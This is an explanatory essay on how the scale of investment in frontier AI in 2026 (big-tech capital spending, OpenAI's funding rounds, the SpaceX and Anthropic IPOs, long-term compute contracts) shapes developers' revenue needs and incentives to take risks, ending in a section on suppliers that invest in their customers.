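# How the scale of investment in frontier AI shapes what developers claim, release and hold back

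## Who pays for frontier AI and how much

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. At the end of 2026 the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Their work is very expensive. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 to $740 billion between them in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, much of it for AI. In the same year SpaceX and Anthropic held the two largest initial public offerings (IPOs) on record, selling shares on a stock exchange for the first time. Investors on this scale expect a return, which may affect what developers claim about their systems and when they release them.

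### Why the models cost so much

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well or completes tasks correctly. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 9,500 years to do this, and 50,000 such chips would need about ten weeks. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $1.5 billion, not including the building, networking or electricity. These are illustrative round numbers and don't describe any particular company's model. They also leave out the many experiments a developer runs while working on each product.

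Developers pay to serve users as well as to train models. A developer trains a model once, but every answer takes fresh computation, so the cost of serving users grows with use. Traditional software makers pay almost nothing to serve one more customer. Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, process far more text than chatbots do. Meta told investors in October that its agent, Muse, was "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expected to improve the agent's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year, according to remarks from big technology companies' quarterly results collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

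Much of the equipment also has a short life. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. The largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and companies have to order power, buildings and chips well before they know how many customers they will have. They therefore need funding to cover the spending until revenue arrives, if it does.

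### Five figures that press reports mix

Headlines about AI money often compare numbers that measure different things. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing power in future years, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Companies make similar commitments to their suppliers, and these can be much larger than current spending. Fitzgerald cites Google figures of $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September and $51.4 billion in capital expenditure for the quarter.

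Revenue is what customers pay over a period, and profit is what remains after expenses. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, so spending $60 billion on servers that last six years lowers profit by only $10 billion a year, though the company pays for them much sooner. A company can therefore report a profit while its free cash flow (the cash its operations bring in, less capital expenditure) is negative. Google's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, although a European fine and a build-up of chips for sale also contributed to that.

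Valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, calculated by multiplying the price of one share by the number of shares. Nobody has paid that sum, and it is based largely on expected future profit.

These measures differed widely at Anthropic's IPO, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and a net loss of $104 billion. Most of that loss came from the accounting treatment of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) rather than from cash spending. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) put the company's contracts for computing power and infrastructure at $900 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months.

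The $1.5 trillion valuation depended heavily on expected growth. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, puts revenue for the first half of the year at $16.2 billion, which leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the valuation is roughly 22 times that. The price was not obviously unreasonable, because revenue had been growing extremely fast, from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. But investors' expectations of further growth must have depended partly on what they thought future models would be able to do.

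### The sector's spending in 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. That was 84% more than a year earlier and brought their total for the first nine months to more than $515 billion. Their full-year forecasts rose between January and July and then barely changed.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
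|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Together | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies have mostly not given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four American companies will likely spend a combined trillion dollars unless the industry deliberately slows down. The market analysts TrendForce forecast $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. This doesn't contradict Fitzgerald's forecast, because TrendForce also counts Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, for a total of nine companies.

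All of these totals include spending on things other than AI, and frontier models account for only part of the AI spending. Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter included $51.1 billion, or about 65%, for its cloud business, AWS. Much of the rest goes on warehouses and its delivery network. AWS also hosts websites, databases and other ordinary computing, and Amazon mentions both "core" and AI work when describing its plans. Google's data centres run search and YouTube as well as Gemini, and Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. AI accounts for most of the growth since 2024, but $720 billion overstates the cost of building frontier AI.

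The totals also leave out costs that fall on other balance sheets. Meta, for example, is taking only a 20% share in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. The totals can also count the same hardware twice. When a developer contracts to rent computing power, the cloud company buys the chips, and the same chips can appear in both the cloud company's capital expenditure and the developer's commitment.

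The spending has become a strain even for these four companies. Their combined free cash flow over the latest twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

### Parents, private investors and the stock market

Alphabet and Meta fund their AI teams from company profits, mostly from advertising, so Google DeepMind does not need to raise venture capital for its next model. Shareholders still monitor the spending, and have more reason to now that free cash flow has fallen, but a weak year in AI would not by itself put either company out of business.

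OpenAI relies on private investors. In March 2026 it completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists the main backers: Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon made $35 billion of its share conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. That condition ties a payment directly to progress in the technology, whereas most investment is tied to progress only through investors' opinions.

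OpenAI sought more funding in the autumn, when investors were less eager. It had received about $11 billion by November 6, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). Press reports said the company had first sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, disputed that the higher valuation came from OpenAI. A second portion of up to $9 billion had not closed. OpenAI plans an IPO for 2027.

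The stock market is the newest source of funding. SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026, which made SpaceX's June listing partly an AI offering, as WNYC's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* notes. Anthropic raised money privately, including $65 billion in May at a $965 billion valuation, before listing in November. Oreskovic calls it the first "pure-play" maker of frontier models to go public, meaning that it has no separate business such as rockets or search.

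| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | June 12, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |
| Price per share | $135 | $83 |
| Valuation at that price | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Value of shares first offered | $75 billion | $81 billion |
| Final amount raised | $85.7 billion | $93.5 billion |

The last two rows differ because the banks that run an IPO usually have an option to buy extra shares at the offer price, and in both cases they used it in full. Most headlines carried the smaller numbers. The final numbers come from SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) and Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). The oil company Saudi Aramco held the previous record, initially raising $25.6 billion in 2019.

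Of the $93.5 billion, $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Nearly all of them make chips or rent out computing power. Amazon and Nvidia are among OpenAI's largest backers. A good deal of the outside money in frontier AI therefore comes from firms that sell to the developers, and Google also competes with Anthropic. When a developer grows, such an investor gains from both its shares and its sales, and it risks losses on both if the developer fails.

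Anthropic's valuation fell by more than $200 billion between the peak and the close of its first day of trading, though its business had not changed. The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed just over $97. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a closing figure below the $1.5 trillion others had reported at the offer price, even though the shares closed above that price. The two figures imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and noteholders but not yet issued. SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation used shares already outstanding, so the comparison in the table may overstate Anthropic's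 value relative to SpaceX's.

A US developer that raises money by going public must first file a prospectus, known as an S-1, and investors can sue over misstatements in it. It must then report its results every quarter. The new shareholders may still have little say in how the company is run. Musk kept 82% of SpaceX's votes, according to Geo News' *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75 billion IPO at $135 a share* (2026).

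### Hype, forecasts and fraud

People who distrust the industry's claims often call them hype. Here the word refers only to promotion that leads people to expect more from a technology, or to expect it sooner, than the evidence available at the time warrants.

An honest forecast can therefore fail without having been hype. Amazon's management told investors in October that AWS could become a trillion-dollar revenue business within five to ten years. If AWS never reaches that, the forecast will have been wrong, but it wasn't hype if management believed it and orders and growth at the time supported it. An exaggerated forecast is still an exaggeration if it happens to come true.

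Fraud is narrower. Roughly, it means deceiving people about facts that matter, knowingly or recklessly, in order to get their money. When Friar said that OpenAI's business had grown 70% in a single quarter, that was a statement about the past, and it is either right or wrong. To invent such a number for investors would be fraud. There is no sign that Friar did, and a correct number is accurate publicity, even when the speaker hopes it will help to raise money. (It would be more informative with a dollar figure attached, which Friar did not give.)

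Hype mostly works through predictions and emphasis, so it can mislead without any false sentence. SpaceX put its market opportunity at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest in human history. Geo News reports that xAI accounts for the biggest part of that figure, while most of SpaceX's revenue comes from its Starlink satellite internet service. A market opportunity is an estimate of what all sellers together might earn, but a buyer of shares could easily read it as a forecast for SpaceX. Whether the figure is hype depends on how good the evidence for such a market is, which reasonable analysts can dispute.

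Whether this much money changes what frontier developers say and do, and whether it pushes them towards speed or caution, is partly a question of fact. Developers that need tens of billions of dollars a year have an obvious reason to describe their systems in ways investors like, and to release them soon enough to earn revenue. They also have reasons to be careful, since shareholders can sue and business customers can leave after a bad failure. These motives are weak evidence of how developers behave. Better evidence would be an internal document, a release date that moved to suit a funding round, or a steady difference between developers that must keep raising money and those with a rich parent company.

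## How spending commitments set the revenue a developer must find

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect roughly $730 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. They have to earn that back before the equipment breaks or goes out of date, and their investors want a return on top. A standard formula converts the outlay into the amount that customers would have to pay each year. A developer that rents its computing power faces the same cost indirectly, because the owner tries to recover it through the rent.

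### From an outlay to a revenue target

Suppose a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years, and its investors want a return of r a year. Let A be the amount the equipment earns each year after running costs. To these investors, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth only 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today. The purchase breaks even when the yearly earnings, discounted in this way, add up to the outlay:

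K = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)ⁿ

Solving for A gives the annuity formula, which banks also use to set mortgage payments:

yearly capital cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Spread over five years at a 10% annual return, $730 billion of spending costs about $193 billion a year. On average, $146 billion of that recovers the original spending and $47 billion is the investors' return.

Customers have to pay more than that, because the company also buys electricity, repairs machines and employs people. If half of revenue is left after those running costs, revenue must be double the capital cost. (The last column doubles the unrounded figures.)

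| Life of the equipment | Capital cost per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $294 billion | $587 billion |
| 5 years | $193 billion | $385 billion |
| 8 years | $137 billion | $274 billion |

The required return matters less than the other assumptions. With a five-year life, raising the return from 5% to 15% raises the capital cost from $169 billion to $218 billion. If the margin after running costs is 30% of revenue instead of 50%, the five-year revenue target rises from $385 billion to $642 billion.

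The lifetime matters about as much and is hard to know in advance. A working chip stops being worth running once a newer chip does the same job for less than the old one costs in electricity and floor space. Google's six-year lifetime for servers is an accounting estimate, and nobody has yet run the newest chips for that long. Buildings last much longer, which lowers the annual cost. If 65% of the $730 billion went on equipment with a five-year life and the rest on buildings that last 20 years, the capital cost would be about $155 billion a year.

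The formula also assumes that equipment earns the same amount every year, but old chips usually rent for less than new ones. If earnings fell by 20% a year over a five-year life, the equipment would have to earn about $275 billion in its first year and $113 billion in its last, so the owner would need customers sooner.

### What AI customers pay now

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to prospectus figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, the two companies together would take in $108 billion in a year, about 28% of the $385 billion target.

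The comparison is partly unfair to the industry, because Google and Meta also earn money from AI through search and advertising, where it is hard to separate from their other revenue, and because some of the $730 billion has nothing to do with AI. Adding the cloud companies' AI sales to the $108 billion would be a mistake, though, since a good part of those sales comes from Anthropic and OpenAI paying for computing.

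The target also covers only one year's purchases. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year, after five years they would own five sets of equipment of different ages. Together these would cost $963 billion a year and require about $1.9 trillion in revenue. That is close to the more than $2 trillion in revenue needed by 2030 that is cited in *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, a February 2026 essay in the policy journal American Affairs. The match doesn't confirm the estimate, but it shows that reaching a number of that size doesn't take extreme assumptions. Spending in 2027 will probably be higher, and each additional trillion dollars adds $264 billion to the yearly capital cost.

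### Anthropic's bills and its cash

Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third, when it was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

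According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from October 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The commitments for that first year exceed the $68 billion that Anthropic would take in over twelve months at its third-quarter rate.

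The bills then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. To pay $117 billion a year without that share rising, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times the current rate. If revenue grew 47% a quarter, it would reach that level in under nine months. At 10% a quarter, it would take nearly three years.

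Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sales raised roughly $118 billion more. With that $250 billion and flat revenue of $17 billion a quarter, it could pay for all its signed commitments to the end of 2030 and have about $5 billion a quarter left for staff, sales and everything else. Those other costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the donation charges, and some of that was probably paid in shares rather than cash. So even with no growth, Anthropic could almost cover its existing commitments and other costs for four years.

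This rough calculation leaves out at least one very large item, Anthropic's agreement to buy capacity on Google-designed chips, called TPUs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to pay $125 to $150 billion for this capacity but excludes the amount from its table of commitments. With that amount added, flat revenue would not be enough. A fall in revenue would widen the shortfall, and Anthropic's customers can leave far more easily than Anthropic can get out of its commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) found that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. At the end of June, customers had contracted to pay only about $10.8 billion in future. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "must grow [its] customer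 base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash these commitments require.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for weak growth, around the tenth percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. If so, it should be able to pay its bills in about nine cases out of ten, and the size of its cash reserve is consistent with that. But he said this before Anthropic signed its largest contracts with Google and Amazon, in March and April 2026, and outsiders cannot check what the company now counts as a tenth-percentile outcome.

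### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI does not publish accounts, so most figures on its finances come from investor presentations, leaks and its suppliers' filings. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate plan than before. In a July presentation, the figure for computing power and infrastructure was $856 billion, 43% more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the second figure may cover more kinds of spending, so part of the increase may not be new spending.

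OpenAI's projected cash burn, the amount by which its cash spending exceeds its cash income, fell, however. In May OpenAI expected to burn about $305 billion between 2026 and 2030, and in July it expected to burn $278 billion. Stan attributes this to OpenAI's partners financing much of the construction. Suppliers buy the chips and buildings, and OpenAI pays them over time. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, OpenAI had no debt at the end of March and only $46 million of capital expenditure that quarter, but it had about $665 billion in purchase commitments.

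OpenAI's expected burn for 2026 then rose far above its plan. In February the company had forecast $25 billion, up from $8 billion in 2025, and in the first quarter it burned only $3.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI开支超预期80%！投资人已“感到厌倦”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. By December it expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The new 2026 figure implies a burn of about $41 billion in the last nine months of the year, or more than $4.5 billion a month. If the July total still held, OpenAI would burn a further $193 billion from 2028 to 2030.

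OpenAI's March funding round came to $87 billion, excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion. That almost exactly matches its expected cash burn for 2026 and 2027, though OpenAI also had some cash before the round. It therefore has less time than Anthropic before it needs outside money again, and investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI has cut the target for its current round to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no rating from the major credit agencies.

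The investors are hesitant partly because of OpenAI's revenue figures. In September OpenAI gave them an annualised revenue figure (revenue from a short recent period, scaled up to a year) of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026). The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below the company's internal expectations for the quarter, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

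OpenAI nevertheless expects revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. Its 2026 forecast implies almost $13 billion in the fourth quarter, and revenue would then have to grow by about 30% in every quarter of 2027. Revenue has grown that fast before, including by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, but two months of flat revenue are a poor start. Under July's plan, revenue would then reach $350 billion in 2030.

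### Which commitments bind

An announced plan to spend $856 billion puts little pressure on a company that can change the plan next year. A contract that requires payment whether or not the company uses the capacity is different. Anthropic had to describe its contracts in its prospectus, so more is known about them than about OpenAI's. These are the largest:

| Supplier to Anthropic | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
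|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161 billion | only after a default |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | only if Google commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
| SpaceX's AI division | up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
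| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | as with Amazon, and for any capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The Broadcom figure comes from September. About 80% of the $518 billion in spending commitments disclosed by then was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

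The SpaceX contracts are much easier to cancel, though press reports often include their full value in totals. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than the combined average yearly minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic could stop most of that spending by the middle of 2027 if demand fell. But SpaceX can also cancel, and it might have reason to do so because it makes a competing model.

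The terms on which OpenAI could cancel its spending commitments are mostly unknown. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on a tracker that a small financial site compiles from company documents, could not find cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI may be able to leave some of them cheaply, or may be more tightly bound than Anthropic. Its own IPO prospectus should make this clear if the listing goes ahead in 2027.

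Even a binding contract can allow some delay. Cloud companies collect most of the money only as they deliver capacity, so a late data centre postpones the bill. Anthropic can also put off some of its rent to Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion in notes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is 9% a year and that Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. A billion dollars of rent put off for two years would grow to about $1.19 billion. Issuing the notes saves Anthropic cash in a bad year but increases the revenue it needs later.

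The other option for a developer with too much capacity is to rent it out, where its contract allows this. In 2026 it would often have found a customer. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter. By December, though, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Renting out capacity is likely to fail when a developer most needs it, because weak demand for AI would leave its competitors with spare capacity at the same time.

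Some of Anthropic's financing also depends directly on growth. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's targets, and with $250 billion available it may never need the money. Still, these written terms reward a developer for selling more and using more computing power, so they are better evidence of pressure than a guess about what investors want.

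### Is it a bubble?

An essay in American Affairs argued that the AI boom is a bubble, meaning investment on a scale that later earnings cannot repay. It said that customers do not pay enough to cover the cost, that only a huge jump in ability could change that, and that language models cannot make that jump because they match patterns without understanding. On this view, companies could repay investors only if superintelligence arrived by about 2028, which the essay ruled out. It also claimed that investors engineered the boom in pursuit of a record IPO, as it says Uber's backers once did, but its evidence for this is mostly the resemblance to Uber.

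Much of this already looks out of date. The essay dismissed the possibility that customers who paid $4 billion in 2024 would soon pay hundreds of billions. They don't yet pay that much, but Anthropic and OpenAI together are likely to take in well over $68 billion in 2026. The essay reported that 3% of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot users pay, but OpenAI announced in December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. The essay also held that language models could automate only low-value work, but about 250 companies each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic in the year to September, and they would be unlikely to spend that much on such work.

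The case that demand justifies the spending rests largely on Anthropic. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, it spent 55% of a far larger revenue, partly because it had fixed much of its capacity in advance and sales grew faster than these costs. By September 2026, customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by an industry blogger, calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

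That is strong evidence that businesses want the product, but weaker evidence that the whole investment will pay off. Anthropic had spent little of its money because most of its bills were not yet due. In the third quarter, its computing costs rose by 77% while revenue rose by 47%. Some of its revenue comes from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell it computing power, own its shares and buy its models. Those sales may be sound, but they give an outsider weaker evidence of demand than sales to a bank or a hospital would.

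OpenAI's flat autumn is weaker evidence of a bubble than it first seems. 虎嗅网 cites the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models as one of the main reasons for it. If that is right, customers may have moved to a competitor while total demand kept growing. But if customers can switch this easily, a developer such as OpenAI could fail to meet its spending commitments even while the industry does well. Investors have also turned against AI shares generally, which makes it harder for OpenAI to raise money whatever its customers do.

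A useful technology does not guarantee investors a good return. Ortutay reports comparisons with the American railroad boom of the nineteenth century, which produced railways that people used but lost many investors their money. The evidence at the end of 2026 shows that some customers will pay for AI, but not that they will pay the roughly $2 trillion a year that continued spending at this rate would require. That is nearly 20 times what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn between them. Other companies' AI revenue will fill some of that gap, and the recent growth in AI revenue, if it continues, would close much of the rest within a few years. If growth slows before then, the cloud companies can cut their next year's orders, but Anthropic will still owe minimum payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036.

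## Who gains and who loses when a developer takes risks

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the minimum sums it owes them however well or badly its business does. Its shareholders have no guaranteed payment and own whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. People with a financial stake in the same developer can therefore want it to take very different risks, which is why the mix of shares, loans and contracts matters as well as the total investment.

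### How a bad bet can pay shareholders

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company fails, its lenders cannot collect the shortfall from shareholders, but if it does very well, the shareholders keep all the extra gain. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out that limited liability moves risk to someone else rather than removing it.

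Suppose a company must choose between two plans. The safe plan would make it worth 100. The risky plan would make it worth 250 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, an average of 75. The company also owes a fixed sum, and shareholders get whatever is left after the company pays it, or nothing if nothing is left.

| Fixed obligations | Plan | Shareholders expect | Lenders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
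| 80 | Safe | 20 | 80 |
| 80 | Risky | 0.3 × 170 = 51 | 0.3 × 80 = 24 |
| 10 | Safe | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | Risky | 0.3 × 240 = 72 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

With obligations of 80, the risky plan destroys 25 of value on average, but shareholders gain 31 because lenders lose 56. With obligations of 10, shareholders would bear most of the loss, so they prefer the safe plan. They start to prefer the risky plan when obligations reach about 36.

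Jensen and Meckling compared shares in an indebted company to a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders can in effect buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, or they can walk away. This option is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain. They also compared the shareholders to a poker player who has borrowed nearly all of the money on the table. They thought nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000.

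Lenders can anticipate this, and if they expect the risky plan, they will pay only 24 for a promise to repay 80. An owner who sells them that promise ends up with 24 + 51 = 75, instead of the 80 + 20 = 100 available if lenders could rely on the safe plan. The owner therefore bears the whole loss of 25 and has a reason to offer guarantees. Loan contracts often include conditions called covenants, such as a limit on further borrowing, and a company may pay an outside auditor to reassure its lenders. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could rule out every dangerous choice, because lenders would almost have to run the company themselves.

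People outside the company can't protect themselves in this way. Suppose success under the risky plan is worth 400 instead of 250. The plan is then worth 120 on average, and even shareholders in a company with no debt prefer it. If failure also causes 100 of damage to outsiders, the average external harm (damage to people other than the company and its customers) is 70, and the plan is worth only 50 to everyone combined. A court can order compensation, but the failed company has nothing to pay it with. Unlike lenders, the victims never agreed to take this risk and received no interest for it.

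Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether AI developers could pay damages of $20 billion, which it estimates is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt. The assessment of Anthropic is out of date, since the company had roughly $250 billion available after its November share sales. A disaster costing several trillion dollars would probably still bankrupt any of these companies.

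Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, adds that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail. If lenders expect a rescue, they have less reason to charge a risky company higher interest, and taxpayers bear a loss that the owner would otherwise have paid for in advance.

### Venture funds, lenders, staff and founders

A venture fund spreads its clients' money over many young companies and expects most of them to fail. If it puts $10 million into each of 20 companies, and one returns sixty times its money while the other 19 return nothing, the fund has tripled its $200 million. The fund can survive the failure of any one company far more easily than that company's founder can, which makes it tolerant of risk. It still has no reason to favor plans with lower expected returns, because a portfolio of them would earn less on average.

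The fund's managers have a stronger reason to gamble. They commonly receive about a fifth of the profit and bear little of any loss. If clients had put 100 into the company in the example, the safe plan would earn the managers nothing, while the risky plan would earn them 30 with probability 0.3, or 9 on average. Losses on the fund's other companies weaken this incentive, because managers usually share in the profit of the whole fund.

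Frontier developers are now too large for this kind of investor, however. Someone who bought into OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion would need it to reach $51 trillion for a sixtyfold return. Early backers already have enormous gains to protect. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing shareholders offered 23.6 million of the 825 million shares in the IPO, or less than 3%. This is only weak evidence against the charge in American Affairs that investors are chasing an IPO payday, because early shareholders can sell later.

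Lenders want a developer to survive but gain nothing extra if it does very well. OpenAI gets its computing power through purchase commitments rather than debt, so its suppliers are the nearest thing it has to lenders. Unlike lenders, though, the suppliers have yet to provide most of what OpenAI has promised to pay for. If OpenAI failed, they could rent the machines to someone else and would lose only the difference in price and the rent for any months the machines stood idle.

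Investors had already allowed for the expected bills when they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so dividing its $900 billion of commitments by that valuation does not put its shareholders in the position of those who owe 80. At late-2026 valuations, shareholders in both companies have a great deal to lose, which puts them nearer the case with obligations of 10. But that wealth rests mostly on expectations, and it could shrink much faster than the contracts run out.

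Employees who hold ordinary shares have the same financial interest in a plan as other shareholders, but those who hold share options do not. An option to buy the whole company for 80 would be worth 20 under the safe plan and an average of 51 under the risky one. These are the same payoffs that shareholders of the indebted company receive, even if the employees' own company has no debt. However, staff depend on one company for both their savings and their salaries, so its collapse would hurt them more than it would hurt a fund.

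Trout mentions one occasion when staff used their power. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The employees had shares to protect, but also careers, ties to colleagues and loyalty to Altman, so the episode is poor evidence of how share ownership alone affects what employees do.

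A founder who owns 5% of a company and spends $1 billion of its money on a personal aim loses only $50 million. Jensen and Meckling described this problem for managers in general, mainly with perks in mind. In AI, the personal aim may be to build superintelligence first or to make it safe, and the founder's share of the loss is the same either way. American Affairs quotes Altman as saying "I don't care, I genuinely don't" about burning $50 billion a year, so long as OpenAI can pay its bills on the way to human-level AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would rather risk "misspending a couple of hundred billion" than miss superintelligence. These remarks are direct evidence that both men are willing to take financial risks, but they don't show that either would accept more danger to the public.

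Jensen and Meckling also saw a reason for managers to be more cautious than shareholders would like. If lenders can dismiss the managers of a bankrupt company, managers who could not easily find another job that pays as well will try to avoid bankruptcy, even when a gamble would benefit shareholders.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon is a shareholder, supplier and customer of Anthropic. It has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion of further funding, and Anthropic owes it at least $110 billion for computing power by 2036. Some of Amazon's funding can therefore return to it as sales. Critics call such deals circular and worry that suppliers are paying for their own revenue.

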